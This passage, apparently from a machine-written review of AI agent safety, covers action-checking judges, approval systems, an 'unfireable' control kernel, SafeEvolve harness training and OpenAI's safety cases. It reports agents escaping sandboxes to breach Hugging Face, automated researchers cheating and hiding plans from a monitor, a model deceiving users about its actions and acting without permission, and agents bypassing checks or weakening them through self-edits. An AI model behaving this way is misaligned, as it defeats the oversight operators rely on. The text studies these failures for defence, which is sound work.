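The guarantee also assumes that nobody manipulates the text the judge reads. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by η at each of *H* steps, the limit on unsafe tasks rises from δ to

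$$\delta + H\eta$$

An increase of 0.1 percentage points per step could raise the limit from 5% to 15% over 100 steps. In Ray's tests, one fixed alteration raised the miss rates of eight of eleven judges by 20 to 60 points. A stricter threshold can compensate only if η has a known upper bound that is small enough.

### What false alarms cost

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but an agent may make a hundred calls in one task. If false alarms occur independently, the chance of at least one is

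$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

If false alarms were independent, a check that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps would interrupt about 63% of harmless 100-step tasks. To interrupt only 5% of them, it could raise no more than one false alarm in about 1,950 steps. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in unusual tasks, so fewer tasks are interrupted, but those tasks have several alarms each. Anthropic's internal monitor, which blocked about one action in 47,000, would interrupt at most about 0.2% of 100-step tasks even if all its blocks were mistakes.

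Missed violations add up in the same way. If a share *q* of the steps are violations and the judge misses a share β of those, the chance that at least one gets through in *H* steps is

$$1 - (1 - q\beta)^H$$

With one violation in 100 steps and a miss rate of 5%, the result for a 100-step task is about 4.9%.

False alarms are still a burden when every alarm goes to a human. Suppose the airline's agent makes 200,000 calls a day, of which 20 are real violations, and the judge catches 19 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, reviewers also receive about 2,000 false alarms. At one minute per alarm, the reviews take more than 33 hours a day. Reviewers would be strongly tempted to approve every flagged call without reading it, because they would be right 99% of the time.

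### A blocked agent tries something else

When a check blocks an agent's call, the agent may give up, ask the user or try another way, and the operator can't tell which from logs recorded without blocking. Ray proves this with two simple hypothetical agents that behave identically when nothing blocks them. After a first block, one stops and the other makes a new forbidden request. A judge also gives both agents' requests the same scores, so no analysis of old logs and scores can determine how much intervention each agent needs. To find out, the operator has to run the agent with the check switched on.

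Ray did this with a small agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model, running it 949 times under each of three conditions:

| Check | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Lenient, 7-billion judge | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Strict, 3-billion judge | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The strict check stopped most attacks, but the agent lost more than a quarter of its successes. With the lenient check, the agent lost few successes, but attacks didn't fall by a statistically significant amount. The agent was already weak without the checks, so these results are a poor guide to how many successes a strong agent would lose. They also compare two particular settings, not the best that either judge could achieve.

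In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, the strict check prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with it. The lenient check prevented 29, but 22 succeeded only with it. Some of the attacks that succeeded only with a check may reflect ordinary variation between runs, but a refusal also changes what the model reads next, and therefore what it does.

A check that uses earlier steps can do better than one that evaluates each call separately. In a two-step mathematical model of an agent that tries again after a refusal, Ray calculated the lowest intervention cost that kept unsafe tasks to at most 5%. It was 0.551 for a check that used the full history, 0.863 for one that used only the current score and step, and 1.137 for a fixed threshold. A real agent's behaviour is more complicated than this model.

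### Buffer what can be undone, ask about the rest

A harness can interrupt reviewers less often by asking them only about actions that it can't undo. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) bases an approval system on this distinction between reversible and irreversible actions. An action is reversible if the harness holds a recent copy of what the action changes and can restore it without anyone else's help. Editing a file through a temporary copy is reversible, but sending an email, posting in public and paying money are not.

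The harness buffers changes from reversible calls in memory, then either makes them permanent or discards them. The airline's agent could prepare a new itinerary this way and drop it if a later step fails. But a change stays reversible only while nobody else relies on it. If the agent releases the old seat and another passenger books it, the harness can't use its stored copy to get the seat back.

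Every irreversible call goes through four stages:

1. The agent requests the call and gives its reasons, and the harness logs the request.
2. A decision-maker chosen in advance approves or denies it. This can be a person, a remote service or a fixed policy in a file that the model can't reach. If a person doesn't answer in time, the request fails.
3. The harness carries out an approved call and logs whether it succeeded.
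4. A shared number links the entries, so that an auditor can reconstruct what happened.

A person would still have to approve every refund, and Metere expects overloaded reviewers to start approving everything. His remedy is to examine the agent's skills beforehand. Each skill comes with a list of the actions it may take and one of four verification levels:

| Level | Evidence | Irreversible calls |
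|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | All need approval |
| Declared | A trusted person has examined the skill | Those on the list go ahead, others need approval |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with destructive agents | The same, and the session stops if the log doesn't match the effects |
| Formal | A machine-checked proof that the skill keeps to its list | The same as "tested" |

The harness logs the calls at every level. Metere regards the formal level as an aspiration for now. A valid digital signature alone doesn't raise a skill's level, because it identifies who endorsed the skill, not what the skill does.

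The tests compare the log with the actual changes. A run passes if every change has a matching log entry for an approved and completed action, and every such entry has a matching change. This comparison made no mistakes in 27,000 simulated runs, but the result is less impressive because the simulated faults were the mismatches it is designed to find.

The comparison covers the type of action and its target but not its content. If the agent pays the right passenger the wrong amount, the log and the payment still match. The comparison also covers only changes, not what the agent reads. An airline that lets a tested refund skill run without approval therefore still needs exact rules, such as the limit on total refunds.

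Metere also tested the complete product, which his company develops, on 9,724 requests written by ten families of language models. The open-source version stopped 76.3% of the hostile requests and none of the legitimate ones. Metere attributes the hostile requests it missed to requests that turned out not to contain a real fault. With an added behaviour monitor, the product stopped 80.2% of the hostile requests but also 0.6% of the legitimate ones. If that 0.6% rate applied independently to every step, the product would interrupt about 45% of harmless 100-step tasks.

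### Why the agent must not be able to edit the check

Self-improving agents add a further problem because their updates could change these checks, even without bad intent. Ray's strict check lowered the agent's task success by about seven points, so a loop that selects updates by task success and can edit the check would score higher by weakening it.

Updates can also damage a check without changing its code. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) describes agents that rewrite their own harness. All four models tested added a routine that shortens long conversation histories. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, the routine deleted earlier messages, including some of the customers' requests. This ordinary programming mistake lowered the agents' scores on customer-service tasks. An action check that relied on the same history could also no longer tell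 whether a customer had asked for a refund. The check needs its own record of the task, which the agent can't shorten.

Metere's system follows the same principle for skills. The agent can't edit a skill during a session. The system treats any attempt as an irreversible action, which needs approval and is logged even if the reviewer refuses. An approved edit produces a new skill that must pass verification before the next session. No setting may switch off the approval step or the log.

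Checks inside the agent can still be useful. In one run of the hyperagents, the agent accepted 99% of the research papers it reviewed. It had built a routine to detect such one-sided answers, and after a correction its accuracy rose from 49% to 63%. But the routine was part of the program the agent could rewrite, so later versions could have removed it.

### Four requirements for an outside control

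Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, set out what it takes for a control to stay out of an agent's reach. Their company, ARYA Labs, has built a control of this kind, called the kernel, for a system that modifies itself. They require four properties:

- **A separate process.** The control runs as its own program. The agent can send it requests but can't change its code, settings or stored data.
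- **The only path.** Every consequential action has to pass through the control before it takes effect. The agent doesn't get to decide whether to consult it.
- **Failing closed.** If the control is unreachable or gives an invalid answer, the action doesn't happen. The agent also can't start without the control and stops acting if it loses contact for too long.
- **Signed evidence outside.** Each approved action leaves an entry in a log that outsiders can verify. The signatures require a key that the control itself doesn't hold, so tampering with the control would leave traces.

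For the airline, the second property means the refund system accepts payments only through the control. Dobrin and Chmiel contrast this with Galileo Agent Control and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which run inside the agent's process and depend on its software to call them. They acknowledge that such products offer richer rules than the kernel and suggest evaluating those rules at the kernel's checkpoint.

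#### What the proof covers

Dobrin and Chmiel have proved part of the third property in two proofs, one about an abstract model of the control and the other about a piece of the actual program. That piece is a circuit breaker, which stops forwarding requests after repeated failures. After a waiting period, it lets a single trial request through to check whether the kernel is available again. The second proof shows that the breaker never permits a request during the waiting period or a second trial while the first is running.

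The proof covers a small part of the system, a function whose three inputs have three, two and two possible values. An ordinary test can try all twelve combinations. The proof assumes that the inputs are correct, and Dobrin and Chmiel have yet to confirm that the inputs stay correct when the kernel is overloaded. They have tested but not proved the parts that evaluate the policy, check signatures and maintain the log. As with SEVerA, the proof can't show that the rules themselves are good.

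#### What the tests add

The kernel's developers tested it on a copy of their production system, using an agent designed to escape control. The agent attempted 1,000 modifications. The kernel refused all 704 that targeted the protected core and allowed the 296 harmless ones. With the operator's kill switch on, the kernel refused another 300 modifications, 91 of them harmless, so the switch stops all self-modification, whatever its purpose.

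The kernel withstood all 704 attack attempts, but its developers devised them, and no outside team has tried to break it yet. Even if the attempts were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would only put the likely success rate below about 0.4%, and a determined attacker doesn't choose at random. The test also measured only the kernel's decisions and didn't confirm that the approved changes lasted.

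A control is also software, and changing it can alter its behavior. When the developers moved the kernel from one programming language to another, both versions gave identical output on 1,000 test requests. But the first full daily comparison after deployment found nine differences that earlier sampled tests had missed. Dobrin and Chmiel also leave open how to decide which self-modifications to permit, and how to control several agents whose actions are harmful only in combination. The kernel would also carry out a harmful policy if the operator had signed it.

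### How two self-improving systems are contained

The hyperagents and the agents in Xu's study can rewrite almost everything about themselves, so their safety depends on the parts that stay fixed.

| | Hyperagents | Xu's multi-task study |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can edit | Its prompts, tools, memory and control flow, including the part that writes the edits | Any file in its harness |
| What stays fixed | The model, tasks, scoring, number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents | The model, the scoring, and an interface that calls the model, runs commands and records everything |
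| What happens to a new version | It joins the archive, and its score affects how often it becomes a parent | It replaces the old one if it passes a few technical checks |
| Isolation | Containers with limited files, time and computing power, and no general internet access | Sandboxes, with internet access limited to a few sites while the agent edits itself |
| Review | Complete logs and human oversight | A program scans test runs for cheating, and other agents examine what it flags |

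Xu's technical checks confirm that an edit changes only the harness, stays within a limit on new lines and completes a trial run with a simulated model. They don't compare scores, so a worse version can replace a better one. GPT-5.6 Luna's final harness scored 9.2 points lower than its starting one. The hyperagents' archive protects better against this.

Both studies keep the scoring out of the agent's reach. Zhang and colleagues also hide the final test tasks but acknowledge that an agent can still exploit weaknesses in the scores it trains on. Xu's scan addresses that risk more directly, and it found no confirmed cheating in the reported results. Xu recommends that operators keep safeguards outside the harness and review the rewritten code before using it.

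Keeping parts of the system fixed may reduce performance only slightly. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written rule. The differences were not statistically significant, but they give no reason to let the agent change this rule.

Neither study describes a policy check on each command. The agents could act freely inside their sandboxes, and the researchers relied on the sandboxes to contain them. This suits an experiment, but an airline's agent is useful only if it can reach the real booking and payment systems. Sandboxes can also fail. METR reported in August 2026 that, the month before, agents OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

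### Watching sequences of actions

Some mistakes don't show up in any single call. The airline's agent might rebook a passenger, receive an error message, refund her ticket instead and not notice that the rebooking had gone through. Each call is allowed, but together they give her a free flight. A rule can prevent this only if someone thought of the combination beforehand.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes monitoring that examines sequences of actions for this kind of reason. A monitor that examines the whole sequence can detect a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, but it is subject to the misses and false alarms that Ray's theorems describe. It may also detect the pattern only after the first steps have taken effect. The airline could have it review the sequence before each irreversible call, while the refund is still on hold.

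## Whether safety training of the model is enough

Safety training tries to keep the model from making harmful requests, while an action check stops them after the model has made them. If training did this reliably, operators could manage with fewer checks.

### What training and the harness can each do

Safety training doesn't require anyone to write a rule for each step. A model that has learned discretion may use it in situations that nobody foresaw. Training can also work better as models become more capable, because they may draw broader lessons from the same examples. It adds almost nothing to the cost of running the agent. OpenAI's monitoring, by contrast, adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

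The drawback is that weights stay the same between updates. If someone finds a new attack on the airline's agent on Monday, the airline can change the harness that day, while retraining and retesting the model takes longer. Later training can also erode safety, as it did in the self-training experiments by Shao and colleagues. Safety trained into one model's weights is hard to transfer to another model, so an airline that changes its supplier may have to start again.

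Changes to the harness are easier to inspect and reverse, but many of them, such as prompt lines and skills, are only advice that a weak model may ignore or misapply.

More capable agents are also harder to make safe through training, because they take on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted. The risk adds up over a task, as a judge's missed violations do. If each step has an independent 0.05% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful step is about 4.9% in a 100-step task and 39% in a 1,000-step task. To keep the risk at 4.9% in the longer task, training would have to cut the chance of harm at each step to about a tenth of what it was.

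### How SafeEvolve changes both

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvolve*, changed an agent's harness and its weights, and tested the effect of each. Their harness changes are all advice. They cover a safety prompt and a collection of skills, while the tools stay the same. The method, published in September 2026, works as follows:

1. A model with fixed weights works through simulated tasks. Some are ordinary, some contain an attacker's hidden instructions and some are harmful requests. A program scores each trajectory.
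2. A stronger language model reads a summary of the failures and proposes an edit to a single component, either the prompt or the skills.
3. The system runs the old harness (the parent) and the edited one on the same tasks. It keeps the edit if the average score rises by a set margin and safety, ordinary task success and the quality of execution don't get worse. It stores what is needed to reverse the edit.
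4. Once the harness is ready, the model learns to imitate its own successful trajectories under that harness. This supervised training teaches it when and how to use the skills.
5. Reinforcement learning follows, still under the new harness. The model attempts each task eight times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely.

In step 5, ordinary tasks count only for usefulness and harmful requests only for safety. For a legitimate task under attack, the reward combines a usefulness score *U* and a safety score *S*, which in the simplest case are each 0 or 1:

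$$R = 0.25\,U + 0.5\,S + 0.25\,US$$

An agent earns 1 if it answers the passenger and ignores the hidden instruction, 0.5 if it refuses everything, and 0.25 if it serves both the passenger and the attacker. The gap between 1 and 0.5 gives the agent a reason to finish the task safely instead of giving up.

### What each part contributed

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. AgentHarm's harmful score measures how far the agent carries out harmful requests, and its benign score measures success at harmless ones. The last two columns come from AgentDojo's tests with hidden instructions.

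| Version | Harmful score | Benign score | Attack success rate | Tasks solved under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.45 | 83.09 | 2.37% | 60.04% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 63.82 | 85.30 | 1.77% | 26.48% |
| New prompt alone | 43.49 | 83.88 | 1.27% | 58.17% |
| New skills alone | 16.80 | 77.46 | 0.92% | 60.72% |
| New prompt and skills, no training | 15.77 | 79.63 | 1.03% | 59.91% |
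| Training with the new prompt | 33.88 | 84.24 | 1.58% | 41.97% |
| Training with the new skills | 12.27 | 71.31 | 0.79% | 56.77% |

Training with the new skills lowered the harmful score by 44.18 points. The skills alone lowered it by 39.65 points, about 90% as much, without any change to the weights. Reinforcement learning alone made the agent more willing to carry out harmful requests and cut its successes under attack by more than half.

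The safest version is also the least useful on harmless AgentHarm tasks, where its score fell by almost 12 points. The trained version scores 3.5 points lower on harmful requests than the untrained version with the new prompt and skills, but it also scores 8.3 points lower on harmless ones. An airline might reasonably prefer the untrained version, particularly because the published tables give no confidence intervals.

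Mao and colleagues also report a threefold reduction in attack success. This is correct, but the rate started at 2.37%, which left little room for improvement, and fell by 1.6 percentage points.

Much of the harness's benefit came from very general advice. The collection grew from 26 skills to 47 over ten rounds, but its three general skills never changed. One tells the agent to treat outside text as evidence and never as authority. These three alone brought the harmful score to 30.59, about two thirds of the improvement from the full collection. The rest came from more specific skills, many of which are about finishing a task. For example, one is for an agent that has ignored a hidden instruction but keeps retrying a flight booking that the tool rejects as ambiguous. It tells the agent to look up the exact flight before trying again.

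### A second model gives a different answer

For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an older model of the same size, training mattered more.

| Version | Harmful score | Harmful requests refused | Benign score | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.96 | 7.39% | 43.57 | 13.38% | 44.33% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 57.11 | 2.27% | 63.16 | 9.77% | 41.24% |
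| New skills alone | 15.17 | 22.85% | 50.54 | 2.03% | 49.48% |
| Training with the new skills | 15.47 | 71.93% | 63.43 | 2.42% | 60.82% |

Training made the agent more useful and more likely to refuse harmful requests, but the harness accounted for all of the improvement in harmful score and attack success rate. With the skills alone, the agent refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests, so its low harmful score must be due in large part to attempts that failed or stopped halfway. After training, it refused almost three quarters. This difference matters for an agent that keeps improving, because protection that depends on failed attempts disappears as the agent gets more competent.

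Reinforcement learning alone made the model better at carrying out both benign and harmful requests, raising the benign score by about 20 points and the harmful score by about 22.

### What carries over

To see how much safety the weights had gained, Mao and colleagues trained a variant of Qwen3.5-4B by a different method and tested it without the new harness. Its harmful score was 43.57, an improvement of 12.88 points, or about 29% of the full method's improvement. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose situations change more, it solved 8.88% of tasks under attack, down from 15.45%. Mao and colleagues didn't publish results for the main trained model without its harness, so an operator who adopts that model should keep the harness with it.

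The harness transfers to other models, within limits. The researchers gave three other models the prompt and skills developed for Qwen3.5-4B, without retraining. Of these, the 4-billion-parameter model gained most. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little, possibly because it couldn't follow the advice. The 8-billion-parameter model became safer, but on some tests it solved fewer tasks under attack.

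Both trained versions were also tested on attacks from Agent Security Bench, which was not used in training. A backdoor attack on the agent's planning succeeded in 20.0% of cases against the original model, 91.0% after reinforcement learning alone and 2.5% with SafeEvolve. Direct attacks through the prompt remained a serious problem, since 71.9% succeeded with SafeEvolve, down from 89.3%.

### Why some safety training works and some backfires

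Training alone can still make an agent safer. FATE, which trains a model on its own corrected failures, cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B carried out from 71.9% to 12.5% without changing the harness. In the SafeEvolve tests, two earlier safety-training methods achieved roughly half of the full improvement, lowering Qwen3.5-4B's harmful score to about 34.

The absolute numbers from the two studies can't be compared. FATE's tests start from an attack success rate of 83.8% for Qwen3-4B, and SafeEvolve's start from 13.38% for a later release of that model on a benchmark of the same name. The training signals can be compared. In SafeEvolve's reinforcement-learning run, the model had to find good behaviour by trial and error, with one overall reward per trajectory, whereas FATE first gives the model a correct response to a task it has just failed.

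A rough calculation shows why this can matter. The older Qwen3-4B model refuses 7.39% of harmful requests. If its eight attempts at a request are independent, the chance that at least one is a refusal is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0739)^8 \approx 0.46$$

So in more than half of the groups, training has no refusal to reinforce. With the new skills in the prompt, the refusal rate is 22.85% and the chance that a group contains a refusal rises to 87%, so the harness can supply the good examples that training needs. A lack of refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-4B already refused often enough for 94% of its groups to contain one, and reinforcement learning still made it worse. Mao and colleagues attribute that result to unstable learning from the verifier's rewards alone. The run also seems to have skipped the imitation stage, so the missing harness may not be the only cause.

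Imitating successes isn't enough either. SafeEvolve trained Qwen3.5-4B on successful trajectories without the new harness, and the harmful score fell only to 51.56. Those trajectories come from tasks the model already handles well, whereas FATE's training examples come from the model's failures.

### Automating the search for better training

If the right training signal makes so much difference, AI agents could help to look for it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested this on ten known alignment failures, meaning ways in which a model does not behave as people intend. They included deception, flattery of the user and obedience to hidden instructions.

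For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent reads a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, chooses a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any outcome. A monitor then checks the code. The method may not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model. Training a small open model takes about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program then returns the scores.

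For each benchmark *b*, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the share closed on three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no progress. Results of 0.8, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.43 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by mastering some tests and neglecting another. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, maths or instruction-following.

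The leading method for each of the ten problems also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost always to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

The best automated method beat the best idea from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems for which people had proposed ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. The study acknowledges that this comparison favors the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

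In an experiment that more directly tests whether safety training can keep pace, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 had to address all ten problems together because fixing one can worsen another. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, while the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. However, Sonnet 5's search had optimised for this same audit, and the early version had already received some safety-related training.

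The automated researchers also need supervision. Another monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 trajectories, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. In a few, it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the final methods came from a detected attempt. However, the count leaves out any cheating the monitor missed, and the agents weren't trying hard to hide their cheating.

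The speed of this work depends on quick feedback. Five agents with 30-minute training runs can try hundreds of ideas in two days. If a failure appeared only after two days of continuous agent work, each agent could make only one attempt in that time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Their method also needs a benchmark for each problem, so it can't address failures that nobody has recognised yet.

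### A newer model that was less safe

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its leading model, GPT-6 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

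The airline agent's unrequested cancellation is a small example of the second fault. A company with OpenAI's resources can evidently train a new version that is less safe than the last, even on problems it knows how to test for. Its tests detected the regression, much as an admission gate should. OpenAI still treats training as the remedy, since it hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning.

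Release tests don't catch every failure. Earlier in the year, a long-running model that OpenAI was using internally failed in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then wrote new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited use.

### Safety cases that don't rest on training alone

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers prepare structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI's goal is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but OpenAI acknowledges that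 it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines combine three kinds of protection, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit the test environment, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested.
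- **Containment.** Developers should have their own models attack the sandboxes to find gaps, and store the agents' records where nobody can alter them.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should look for harmful actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically.

These protections can interfere with one another. If a grader sees a model's written reasoning during training and rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to leave out its real plans, which would make monitoring less reliable. Under the guidelines, automated graders therefore don't see this reasoning.

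Two incidents provide some evidence of what monitoring adds. OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack on Hugging Face through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but the system's designers already knew about the attack, so an incident in September was a better test. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Monitoring shortened the incident, but only after containment had failed.

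The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. According to OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring while it trains a model, because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. As a model gains wider access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. A sandbox can't contain an agent that issues real refunds, so an airline has to rely more on safety training than OpenAI does during training, and failures of safety training do the most damage in this setting.

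### When a better model outgrows its harness

A harness that suits one model may suit its successor badly. Fan and Huang (2026), in *HELIX*, write the performance of model *M* in harness *H* as *J*(*M*, *H*). After an update from $M_t$ to $M_{t+1}$, the best harness for the old model need not be the best for the new one:

$$\arg\max_H J(M_{t+1}, H) \;\text{ may differ from }\; \arg\max_H J(M_t, H)$$

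An updated model may recover from errors differently, stop at a different point or use certain tools more effectively. Fan and Huang therefore propose a cycle in which developers build a harness, use its trajectories to update the model, and then rebuild the harness for the updated model.

The same reasoning applies to safety checks. Suppose the airline's old model always used the cancel tool, so the airline put its consent check there. A more capable model might write a short script that cancels the booking through a general command tool, bypassing the check. The check would still work with the new model if it met Dobrin and Chmiel's requirement that every cancellation pass through it. Advice can also go out of date. A skill that tells a weak model to give up after two failed searches would hold back a model that could have solved the problem on the third.

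HELIX supports this argument only indirectly, because it never trained an updated model. It ran one model in 65 harnesses, each assembled from parts of four existing coding agents, on 100 programming tasks. The original harness solved 50 tasks and the best new one solved 52. Only two of the 64 new combinations beat the original, and 23 solved nothing. On a second benchmark, those two matched the original, and two other combinations did slightly better. These results show that the fit between a harness and its tasks is delicate, but they measure programming success, not safety. SafeEvolve's transfer tests are more relevant, because the same safety advice had different effects on models of different sizes.

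### Safety and capability over many rounds

The question of whether safety can keep pace calls for a study that follows one agent through many rounds, with its model and harness both changing, and measures safety and capability each time. None of the studies described here does this. Some come close in one respect:

| Study | What it follows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Safety every 10 steps during 200 steps of self-training | Any safety training to counter the decline |
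| FATE | Safety and usefulness over up to five rounds | Ordinary capability training between the rounds |
| DoppelVet | Safety over ten updates | Language-model agents; the programs are tiny |
| SafeEvolve | Ten rounds of harness edits, then one course of training | Repeated generations of model and harness |
| Anthropic's automated researchers | Safety and capability during the search for a training method | Whether the gains survive extensive later training on other tasks |
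| HELIX | One round of harness building | An updated model, and any test of safety |

Mao and colleagues call for experiments over many generations that record the worst setbacks as well as the average gains. Fan and Huang add a useful control, testing each new model in the old harness before rebuilding the harness. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the model or the harness caused a change.

A side experiment in *SafeEvolve* gives reason for concern. The system kept editing the skills while the model was training, with a possible update every ten steps, instead of finishing the harness first. Qwen3.5-4B's harmful score was 27.02, compared with 12.27 with a fixed harness, although its benign score was 12 points higher. The older Qwen3-4B's harmful score rose from 15.47 to 41.04, its refusal rate fell from 71.93% to 6.29%, and its benign score fell slightly.

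The gate compared each edit only with the version just before it, on a limited set of internal tasks. Mao and colleagues conclude that such a loop needs stronger checks on the whole system. They recommend minimum safety levels, a fixed limit on total losses, and verifiers that the loop can't rewrite.
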